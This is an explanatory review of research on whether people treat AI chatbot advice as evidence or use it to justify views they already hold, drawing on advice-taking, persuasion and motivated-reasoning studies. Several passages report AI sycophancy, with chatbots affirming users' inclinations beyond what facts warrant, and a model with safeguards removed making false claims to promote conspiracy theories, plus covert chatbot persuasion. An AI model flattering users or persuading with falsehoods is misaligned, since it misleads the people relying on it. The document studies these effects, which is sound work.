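# Do people use AI advice to update their beliefs or to justify positions they already hold?

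## Two ways of using advice, and how experiments tell them apart

Advice-taking is the use of another party's opinion to form a judgment or make a decision. Psychologists have studied it with a standard laboratory method since the mid-1990s, first with human advisors and later with algorithms. Much everyday advice now comes from chatbots, which use large language models to answer questions in ordinary prose. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) write in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. There are two broad accounts of how people use the answers. They may treat an answer as evidence and revise their beliefs, or they may use it for legitimation, which means justifying a position, to themselves or others, with advice that did not produce the position.

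*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how people consult language models about their own lives with questions such as "Should I take a career risk by quitting my job?" Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks a chatbot this question. She has thought for months about joining a small company and has a resignation letter in her drafts folder. The chatbot goes through her savings and prospects and concludes that the move looks reasonable. On Monday she resigns and tells her sister that she talked it over with an AI and it agreed.

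The transcript doesn't show whether the pharmacist was torn and the answer swayed her, or whether she had made up her mind in March and wanted agreement. The difference would have shown if the chatbot had advised her to stay. She would have waited if she was torn, but if she had already decided, she would have argued, reworded the question or closed the window, and resigned on Monday anyway. Experiments are useful here because the experimenter can randomly assign the answer each person gets and compare how people respond to each one.

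Reading a question closely is a poor substitute for an experiment. Annotators for *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) judged what people wanted from the questions they asked. They mistook questions that implicitly sought validation for requests for information in 6% of cases when the question was addressed to another person, and in 42% when the same kind of question was addressed to an AI. For questions that did seek information, the addressee made almost no difference (80% and 77%).

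### Belief, decision and reasons

Studies of advice measure at least three different things, and people often mistake a finding about one for a finding about another. The first is private belief, such as the probability the pharmacist gives to being better off in the new job. That probability is her prior before the conversation and her posterior after it. The second is her decision whether to send the letter. The third is the reasons she gives to her sister or her employer.

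These can change separately. If she would resign at any probability above one half, a shift from 60% to 80% changes her belief a lot but not her decision. She might also follow advice she does not believe, so that someone else shares the blame if it goes badly. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) lists sharing responsibility and validating one's own opinion among the known functions of advice. Or the advice may improve her speech without changing her belief or her decision.

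How much AI advice appears to influence people can depend on whether a study records their ratings of the advice or their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for a real £97 prize and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisors, by about 0.9 of a standard deviation on each scale. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

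Donations would have stayed flat if people had ignored the chatbot, but also if they had used it to justify an amount they had already picked, so the flat donations don't prove that the conversations did nothing. The chatbot explicitly or implicitly affirmed what the participant was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, against 47% for the human advisors, and affirming a plan doesn't change it. Maier and colleagues point out that a sycophantic advisor has plenty of room to supply justifications when a decision has no objectively correct answer. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing what participants said afterwards when someone asked why they had kept the money.

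### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of what psychologists know about advice comes from the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, the judge, gives an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate of the same quantity, and then gives a final one. The first experiment in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) is typical. Twenty-seven students each estimated the distance in kilometres between sixty pairs of European capitals and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the estimate of an advisor who had supposedly come seventh out of a hundred in an earlier round, and gave a second estimate and confidence rating. The five most accurate students won cinema vouchers. The advice actually came from a computer, which raised or lowered the student's own first estimate by between 5% and 75%. This let the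 researchers control how far the advice was from that estimate.

The usual measure of the result is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Someone who first estimates 200, sees advice of 300 and ends at 240 has moved 40 out of a possible 100, so the weight on the advice is 0.4. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, averaging the two numbers gives 0.5, and adopting the advice gives 1.

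People mostly stay closer to their own initial judgment than to the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 129 datasets and 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.42. The real figure is probably somewhat lower, because the paper's tests suggested that studies with low weights are missing from the published record, and because researchers commonly score a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average.

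Whether 0.39 is too little weight depends on the advisor. In *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Bednarik and Schultze (2015) show that if both estimates are independent and normally distributed around the truth, the best weight for the advice is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of the judge's and the advisor's. Advice from an equally good estimator should therefore get a weight of 0.5. If the judge's error variance is three times the advisor's, the advice should get 0.75. A weight of 0.39 would be exactly right if the advisor's error variance were about 1.6 times the judge's, so the pooled figure alone doesn't show that people are stubborn. Stronger evidence comes from advisors about whom participants heard nothing good or bad, typically other people like themselves. The natural benchmark there is 0.5, and Bailey and colleagues found 0.37. The weight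 was 0.48 for advisors whom the experimenters presented as good and 0.32 for those they presented as poor.

Few people in such experiments respond to advice the way an average of 39% suggests. Bednarik and Schultze cite four earlier experiments in which judges chose either their own estimate or the advisor's in close to half of all cases, and took the simple average of the two in only about a fifth.

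Researchers have several compatible explanations for why people overweight their own estimates. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two: people anchor on the number they gave first, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. If anchoring matters, the method may produce some of the effect, since it makes people commit to a number before they hear the advice. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes the discount to people's confidence in their own decision combined with low trust in the advice. Overrating one's own ability cannot fully explain the effect, because in one experiment in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants knew both their own accuracy and the adviser's, and still leaned towards their own judgement when nothing in the record justified it.

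This literature uses questions in which people have no stake, such as the distance from Rome to Paris. People still discount advice on these questions, so a weight on advice below one half doesn't show that someone wanted to keep a cherished view. To detect that motive, a study has to show that people discount unwelcome advice more than equally good advice they have no feelings about.

### What the weight of advice leaves out

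If the advisor also says 200 to the person who said 200, the denominator of the formula is zero and the weight of advice is undefined, so researchers discard the observation. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) describes dropping such trials as recommended practice. In that study, people estimated the size of crowds in photographs and showed algorithm appreciation, giving the same advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. Dropping these trials is unavoidable with this formula, but it removes the cases where the advisor confirmed what the person already thought, which are the cases the legitimation account is about.

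Advice that nearly agrees causes a milder form of the same trouble. In the distance experiment of Schultze and colleagues, students left their estimate untouched in about 80% of cases when the advice was closest to it. The formula scores those trials as zero, as though the student had ignored the advisor. The confidence ratings contradict that. Confidence rose most after the nearest advice, and the gain faded as the advice moved away, until at a gap of around 35 to 40% it no longer differed from zero. The students had used the advice; they had used it to feel surer. (They had no way of knowing that the computer had derived the "agreement" from their own answer and that it was therefore worth nothing.)

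Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, treat a person's opinion about a quantity as a spread of probability over possible answers, with the best guess at its centre. Agreement from a good advisor hardly moves the best guess but narrows the spread, so they propose a measure, the influence of advice, that captures changes in both. They also note that because most people are overconfident to begin with, advice that agrees with them can leave their accuracy unchanged and make their overconfidence worse.

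The pharmacist's question doesn't involve a number. For choices like hers, researchers count how often people switch, or ask which way they lean before the advice and compare that with their final decision. They ask about confidence separately. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, did this with a mock AI symptom checker. Eighty-one people read short descriptions of patients, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a scripted recommendation that confirmed or contradicted their choice, and chose again. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials where the recommendation contradicted it and 1.2% of those where the recommendation confirmed it. Confidence rose by 0.96 points after confirmation and fell by only 0.09 after contradiction.

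The switching looks like updating, or even like deference. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues read the confidence ratings as a sign of confirmation bias, arguing that someone equally sensitive to both kinds of evidence would lose about as much confidence from a contradiction as they gain from a confirmation. But a person who switches is rating a different diagnosis the second time, which weakens this inference. Suppose a participant gives her own diagnosis a probability of 50% and the two others 25% each, and thinks the AI names the right one 60% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. If the AI agrees with her, Bayes' rule raises her confidence to 75%. If it names one of the others, her own diagnosis drops to 33% and the AI's rises to 50%, so she switches and reports 50% confidence, the same as before. Her ratings rise after a confirmation and don't fall after a contradiction, even though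 she followed Bayes' rule in both cases.

The trials in which people stuck to their diagnosis after a contradiction are better evidence. In those trials, confidence fell by 0.36 points, much less than it rose after confirmation. The comparison is still imperfect, because people who stick to their diagnosis are likely to be those who trusted the AI least, whereas the confirmation trials include everyone. Confidence ratings are essential for measuring how agreement affects people, but a larger rise after confirmation than fall after contradiction does not by itself show bias.

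### Four terms, and what each account predicts

Motivated reasoning is processing information to reach the conclusion one wants rather than an accurate one. Confirmation bias is seeking, noticing or trusting information more when it fits what one already believes, whether or not one wants the belief to be true. For example, a man who believes he is seriously ill may see every headache as proof, even though he dreads being right. Automation bias is following a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. If people often switch their answers after an AI contradicts them, the cause may be automation bias rather than careful updating.

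Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user beyond what the facts warrant. It makes the AI's agreement weaker evidence that the user is right. In the diagnosis example, an AI that repeated whatever the participant had chosen would give her no reason to move from 50%. Someone who uses advice as evidence should therefore gain less confidence from a chatbot's agreement after learning that it agrees with everyone, while someone looking for support has no such reason to mind.

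Two further kinds of behaviour come before the advice, namely how people phrase the question and which advisor they choose. Cheng and colleagues distinguish asking a model for a judgment or decision from asking it to set out competing considerations. This distinction is helpful, but it doesn't separate the two uses of advice, because a person can ask for a verdict in order to follow it or in order to quote it. Whether the wording shows which answer the person hopes for is more revealing. On the choice of advisor, Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 participants state a leaning and then make a decision, with or without a chatbot conversation in between. They also measured how willing participants were to use the same chatbot again for a later decision, so one can compare demand for more and less agreeable versions.

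The table shows the predictions for people who use advice in only one of the two ways. People may well do some of each, and someone who barely changes their mind when contradicted could just as easily distrust the advisor as want to have been right.

| Observation | If people use advice as evidence | If people use advice for legitimation |
|---|---|---|
| Movement when the AI contradicts them | They move towards the advice, and further for a more accurate advisor | They move little, and less than they would for equally good advice on a matter they do not care about |
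| Confidence when the AI confirms them | It rises in so far as the AI could have disagreed | It rises even if the AI agrees with everybody |
| The questions they ask | Neutral wording; requests for the case against their leaning | Wording that reveals the hoped-for answer; requests for arguments on one side; rephrasing after an unwelcome reply |
| The advisor they choose | The more accurate one, even if it often disagrees with them | The more agreeable one, even at some cost in accuracy |

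## The case that people treat AI advice as evidence

Researchers who hold that people use AI advice as evidence make two claims. The first is that people given only a machine's estimate move towards it, often further than they would towards the same estimate from a person, and that they move further the better they expect the machine to be. The second is that a chatbot's arguments change people's minds, even about conspiracy theories and party politics, where psychologists have often assumed that facts have little effect. Most of the experiments on estimates are older than ChatGPT, while nearly all of those on arguments date from 2024 or later.

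### One number, two labels

In the first experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, and accurate answers entered them in a raffle for $10. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the truth. Only the label differed. Some participants read that the number was the average guess of people in an earlier study, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is a simple algorithm. The weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. Confidence also rose more with the algorithm label, by 8.6 points out of 100 compared with 4.5.

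Logg and colleagues then turned to matters of taste. Participants forecast where songs would stand in that week's American singles chart, or predicted how attractive and funny a stranger would find someone. In the second task, they gave advice a little over 0.1 less weight when it came from people than when it came from an algorithm. The team also showed the materials for this task to 119 researchers and offered them a better chance at $100 for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers expected the opposite result, predicting that participants would give 0.14 more weight to advice from people.

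| What participants estimated | Participants | Weight of advice, "algorithm" | Weight of advice, "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart positions of ten songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How a stranger would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The man's weight again, with one person as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Age, judged by eye | 671 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

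When Logg and colleagues let another 52 people choose their adviser for the weight task, 39 picked the algorithm.

In the age experiment, participants read that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and that the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people. The best weight is 0.5 for advice from one equally good stranger and close to 1 for the pooled judgement of 314 people. Participants gave the stranger 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, so they preferred the algorithm but underweighted it by much more. People can therefore show algorithm appreciation, which means favouring an algorithm's advice over a person's, and still use algorithms far too little.

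Participants preferred algorithms less strongly when the alternative was their own judgement. Logg and colleagues told 403 people that they would guess where a US state ranked for airline passengers, and asked them to choose in advance whose answer would decide their bonus. The algorithm was the choice of 88% of those offered another participant's answer as the alternative, and 66% of those who could choose their own. Some apparent dislike of algorithms is therefore probably attachment to one's own opinion, which also makes people discount human advice.

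People's use of advice also depended on their expertise. Seventy US national security professionals and 301 laypeople guessed the man's weight and estimated the probability of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack, and Britain triggering its exit from the European Union by mid-2017. The laypeople gave more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and with the algorithm label their forecasts were less accurate than the laypeople's. Logg and colleagues conclude that the experts were less accurate because they ignored the algorithm. That conclusion is less certain than the finding that the experts gave advice little weight, because it rests on three events and the advice was badly wrong about one of them. It put the chance of cyber sanctions at 12%,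 and they were imposed two days before the deadline.

The crowd-counting experiments of Bogert and colleagues give some reason to doubt that people follow an algorithm's advice just because the label sounds impressive, which would be closer to automation bias than to weighing evidence. Across three experiments with about 1,500 people, the researchers attributed the same number either to "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or to the average guess of 5,000 people. The algorithm label added about 0.11 to the weight of advice in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, where each participant saw both labels. The effect was larger on hard photographs, where people have more reason to want help. In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true count. Participants gave this inflated advice less weight than accurate advice, by 0.11 when it came from the crowd and by more than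 0.14 when it came from the algorithm. So they were still checking the advice against the picture, at least as strictly when it came from the algorithm.

*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence by comparing different tasks. Participants dated paintings, recognised American cities, guessed incomes from census data and spotted sarcasm in Reddit posts. Everyone read that the adviser was 80% accurate, and the advice was the same whether it was labelled with a picture of a computer or of a person. For paintings, cities and incomes, about two thirds of participants thought an AI would do better than an average person, and participants were more likely to revise their answers when the advice carried the AI label. For sarcasm, 80% thought people would do better, and participants were more likely to revise their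 answers when the advice carried the human label. Once participants did revise an answer, they used the advice in much the same way under either label. This is roughly how someone weighing evidence would behave, because the label mattered through what people believed about the adviser's competence at each task. A strict Bayesian would have relied more on the stated accuracy, but might reasonably have doubted that it applied equally to both advisers.

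### Algorithm aversion after a mistake

Logg's researchers had a reason to predict the opposite. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had introduced the term "algorithm aversion" after finding that participants who saw an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to stake their bonus on its forecasts. They chose their own forecast or another person's instead, which cost them money because the algorithm was more accurate on average than the people. Participants were more forgiving of human errors.

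Logg and colleagues quote later papers that overgeneralize the finding, citing it as proof that people trust humans more than computers. But in the 2015 study's control conditions, participants who had seen no track record either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. The 2015 and 2019 results are compatible because the 2015 finding describes people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while the 2019 finding describes people who had not. A person can also treat advice as evidence and still react too strongly to an error.

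Later work casts doubt on even the narrower result. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, presented in 2026, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues tested whether hybrid advice, which combines human and algorithmic judgement, would reduce algorithm aversion. To produce the aversion, they showed participants feedback in which the algorithm was good but imperfect. The aversion did not appear in either of their two preregistered studies. Participants discounted identical advice less when they believed it came at least partly from an algorithm, and the hybrid did no better than the algorithm alone.

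Dietvorst's participants had to stake their bonus on one forecast or the other, whereas participants in a judge-advisor experiment can move part of the way towards the advice. Someone could refuse to let a machine that has erred make a decision and still move a third of the way towards its answer. Aversion may therefore persist in all-or-nothing choices, but it has little support as a general account of how people use algorithmic advice.

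### What arguments do to firm beliefs

People can judge a bare estimate only by its source and whether it looks plausible. Chatbots also give reasons, and a hard test of whether those reasons persuade people is to use them against beliefs people hold despite strong evidence.

In a 2024 study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain why. A language model condensed each answer into a single statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then argued against the statement over several exchanges, replying to the participant's reasons, and the participant rated it again. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in another. Earlier attempts to correct such beliefs had typically had modest effects.

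The result did not show why belief fell. People may have found the facts persuasive, deferred to a machine that seemed neutral, or responded to a patient and friendly conversation. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations by changing one feature of the treatment at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. In the first, the standard conversation lowered belief from 80.5 to 69.6, a fall of 10.9 points. Belief fell by 9.1 points when participants were warned that the AI would try to change their minds, 11.9 when the exchange was presented as a debate, and 13.8 when the model was told to keep its replies short. None of these falls differed reliably from that in the standard version. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

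The experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than half the standard effect, so friendliness or apparent neutrality may still contribute something. But facts clearly accounted for much of the effect. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation, compared with 1.4 points in a control group that chatted about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs. A single message tailored to the participant's reasons, without any conversation, lowered belief by 11.8 points.

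These people were contradicted on beliefs that often mattered to them. Among those who had called the theory very or extremely important to their view of the world, belief still fell by 8.0 points on average across the versions of the first experiment that used evidence. This drop is hard to explain if people consult advice only to defend a position. Of the participants who began above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5% ended below it after the standard conversation in the first experiment and 23.1% in the second. Most still believed the theory, but with less confidence, as one would expect of people with a strong prior who have heard one good case against it.

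People who respond to evidence don't always end up closer to the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a model argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when arguing in favour. More than a quarter of the checkable claims the model made in favour of the theories were false. In a second experiment, which used the ordinary GPT-4o, one participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the conversation, then fell to 10% after a further conversation that corrected the false claims.

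That participant was an extreme example of a general pattern. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points and left people more sceptical than they had been at the start. Telling the ordinary model to use only accurate arguments reduced its effect when promoting conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds, to 4.6 points, while its effect when debunking them held up at 11.0 points. People in these experiments updated on what looked like evidence, whether it supported or undermined the conspiracy theory, and had little means of checking it. They had also said they were unsure, so they had less of a position to defend than the believers studied in *Just the Facts*.

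### Politics, and how AI compares with human persuaders

Political views are the other main subject of this research. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes a study in *Nature* in which about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the average effect of the political advertisements tested in the two previous elections. In experiments with 19,145 people and seven models, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

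Skilled human persuaders are a stronger comparison for AI than advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Relative to that group, ordinary people recruited online raised agreement by 4.7 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3 after about eight hours of paid research. The AI models raised agreement by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% came to support it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking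 to a person.

The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had spent another eight hours studying its methods. Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

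There are two possible explanations for the link between the number of claims and persuasion. More claims may give people more evidence, or a better chance of hearing the argument that matters to them. Or people may take a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one. The design doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but other results give reason to doubt the first. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and participants who heard more falsehoods were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

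Most of the change also wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 of them rerated the policies. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. Because some of the AI's effect lasted for months, participants probably hadn't merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But those who had revised an opinion mostly drifted back, whether because they forgot the arguments or because they heard other arguments.

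*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports another experiment, in which researchers told a chatbot to either strengthen or weaken participants' stated views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations meant to weaken a view lowered participants' confidence in it for up to 21 days, while those meant to strengthen it had no detectable effect. If people were mainly looking for support, we would expect the supportive conversations to have worked best. People weighing evidence would gain less from those conversations because they had probably already heard the arguments for their own side.

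### Persuasion without trust

An AI's argument can change people's views even if they don't like or trust the AI. Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, gave 196 people two legal cases, one about parole and one about an insanity plea, chosen because opinion on them was evenly split. Participants rated their support for a decision from 0 to 100, read an argument from a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor", and rated it again. Arguments for parole raised support by 5.1 points, and arguments against lowered it by 8.9. In the insanity case, the corresponding shifts were 8.8 and 7.3 points. The AI label made no detectable difference to these shifts, but participants approved of the AI less. In the insanity case, they gave it an approval rating of 49 out of 100, compared with 59 for the advisor without the AI label.

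In a second study, 211 people each read one case and heard opposing arguments from a human and an AI. The two were again about equally persuasive. Participants trusted the AI slightly less than the human on competence and reliability, and much less on moral qualities such as integrity (2.5 against 3.5 on a 0–5 scale). How much participants changed their views was unrelated to how much they approved of the adviser or trusted it.

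As in Maier and colleagues' charity experiment, people's ratings of the adviser did not predict its influence well. But when Costello and colleagues pooled *Just the Facts* with the 2024 experiments, each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, went with a further 2.1 points of belief change. Their sample of 2,594 people was large enough to detect a modest link that Aydin and Malle's samples might have missed, and they measured trust in AI generally, before the conversation. Participants with low trust still moved by 10.7 points. Credibility also mattered in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), where telling people that ChatGPT was politically biased made it less able to correct their misconceptions about economic policy.

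Source effects can also work through something other than credibility. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. The same language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial position, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino found that many people see an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it. This fits poorly with the evidence account, because the extra persuasion came from people raising fewer objections, which is closer to resisting less than to judging the source more reliable.

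### Stakes and instructions

This case is also limited because people have no personal stake in estimation tasks. If they move towards the advice, that shows people can use it as evidence when no preferred conclusion is at risk. The same is true of people who change their diagnosis on the advice of a mock symptom checker. Aydin and Malle raise this problem about their own work, in which participants watched a legal case from outside and never had to act on their opinion.

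The conspiracy experiments address part of this objection, because many participants cared about the belief. But moving a slider in an anonymous survey is easy, and someone who concedes a point there might still defend the theory in front of friends. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested something closer to public commitment by asking participants to write mock social media posts. Conversations in which the AI argued against a conspiracy theory changed the posts considerably, while those in which it argued for the theory had little effect. People may hesitate to repeat a dubious claim in public even when it has shifted their private belief.

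Donations are a better test of whether a change of mind affects a decision. Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7. Maier and colleagues found no such rise in donations, but they used a larger sum and a chatbot that mostly affirmed people's inclinations. Hackenburg's chatbot followed an instruction to win donations with concrete facts about what they achieve. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

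The larger weakness of the persuasion experiments is this instruction. Researchers decided that the AI would take the other side, and they paid participants to stay for the conversation. *Just the Facts* addresses this weakness a little. When Costello and colleagues told the model to inform people instead of persuading them, belief still fell by 11.6 points, so deliberate persuasion was unnecessary. But they still instructed the model to supply counterarguments. A chatbot that left them out, or waited for the user to ask, would give people much less to update on.

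Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's views by arguing against them during ordinary use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 of a standard deviation, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

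The 21-point result is consistent with the rest of the persuasion literature. The 1-point result doesn't necessarily mean that people resisted the arguments, since users who seldom mentioned economic policy would seldom have encountered them. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) reaches a similar view in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, because any campaign could now use these systems cheaply, yet no effects are visible outside the laboratory.

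The difference between 1 and 21 points suggests that how people use advice depends a great deal on whether they hear the other side at all. In most of these experiments, the researcher decided whether they would. The pharmacist who asked whether to leave her hospital chose her own chatbot and wording, and nobody had told the chatbot to argue for staying.

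## The case that people use AI advice to support what they already think

People who consult a chatbot often have a leaning before they begin. According to the legitimation account, these people largely look for reasons to do or believe what they already favour, and an AI that produces reasons on request makes this much easier. Psychologists developed the underlying theory decades before today's chatbots, and only a few experiments have tested it directly on AI.

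### Reasons on request

Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that someone who wants to reach a conclusion tries to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accepts the conclusion only if she succeeds. The bias enters as she builds the case. A student who wants to do well at university, for example, may recall her past successes more readily than her failures, and come up with a theory of why her personality suits academic work. She feels objective because she doesn't notice that she would have recalled other things if she had wanted the opposite conclusion.

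In Kunda's account, people build these cases from what they can remember and piece together, and when they find too little, they have to accept the unwelcome conclusion. A chatbot would make it easier to find enough. If the pharmacist can think of only two reasons to leave the hospital, she can ask for ten and keep the three her sister will find hardest to answer. Because she didn't come up with these reasons herself, they may also look to her like the view of the dispassionate observer she was trying to satisfy.

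Nobody could have tested this in 1990. Kunda also held that strong arguments often force people to accept conclusions they dislike, so the theory doesn't imply that AI will always help people believe what they want. A chatbot can supply such arguments, as it did for the conspiracy believers in Costello and colleagues' experiments.

People also need a motive to prefer one conclusion. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) review research on when such motives arise. They think the strongest candidate explanation is that the conclusion matters to a person's identity or self-image. A coffee drinker might resist the news that coffee is unhealthy because being a coffee drinker is part of how she sees herself. The question is still open, since similar biases appear in simple learning tasks with no personal stakes. But if identity matters most, experiments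 on crowd sizes and airline rankings will seldom trigger motivated reasoning.

### Justifying oneself to other people

The people Kunda describes are mainly persuading themselves. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that humans evolved the ability to reason mainly because it helped them justify their actions to others and win arguments. People therefore find reasons for their own side easily and don't examine them very hard. They examine other people's arguments more critically, but accept good ones.

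In the persuasion experiments, the chatbot argued against people's views, and it often persuaded them. For the pharmacist, it is more like a helper that supplies arguments she plans to use, so she has little reason to look for flaws in them. Mercier and Sperber's theory is therefore compatible with both large effects in persuasion experiments and little change of mind in everyday use.

Harvey and Fischer (1997) found that people also take advice partly to share responsibility for a judgement. This motive differs from wanting support for a position. A manager who asks an AI which supplier to choose may have no preference and just want to be able to blame the AI if the choice goes wrong. If she does have a preference and the AI agrees with it, the advice can both support her position and share the responsibility. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*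 (Liu and Moore, 2025) cites early research by Dong and Bocian suggesting that an AI's agreement can give people license to make a decision and shift some of the responsibility for it onto the AI.

When the advice is unwelcome, people's wish to support their own view conflicts with their wish to avoid blame. A manager is more exposed to blame if she overrides an AI's written recommendation than if she never asked for one, so she may follow the recommendation just to protect herself.

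An audience can also make people more careful. Kunda describes experiments in which participants who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and considered more alternatives. The expectation helped only if they had it before they saw the information. These participants had no reason to prefer one answer, so the result may not apply to someone who does. Still, it suggests that the pharmacist would think harder about the chatbot's answer if she expected her sister to question her before reading it than if she found out afterwards.

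### One set of studies, two sides

In the best-known experiment on motivated reasoning, from 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 students, half of whom supported capital punishment and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so they could tell whether students were objecting to the method or the result.

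Supporters and opponents each found the study that agreed with them more convincing, whichever method it used. After reading both studies, they also reported that their views had moved further apart, so each side had apparently taken balanced evidence as support for its position. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, later found a likely mechanism in two experiments. Participants spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker. People could now use a chatbot to do much of that refuting.

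The finding about ratings has held up better than the finding that the two sides moved apart. Lord and colleagues asked students how much their views had changed, and people may report such changes inaccurately. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found polarization on capital punishment when people reported their own attitude change. But *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concluded that mixed evidence seldom turns a moderate view into an extreme one. Some apparent polarization came from people who began neutral and settled on a moderate position.

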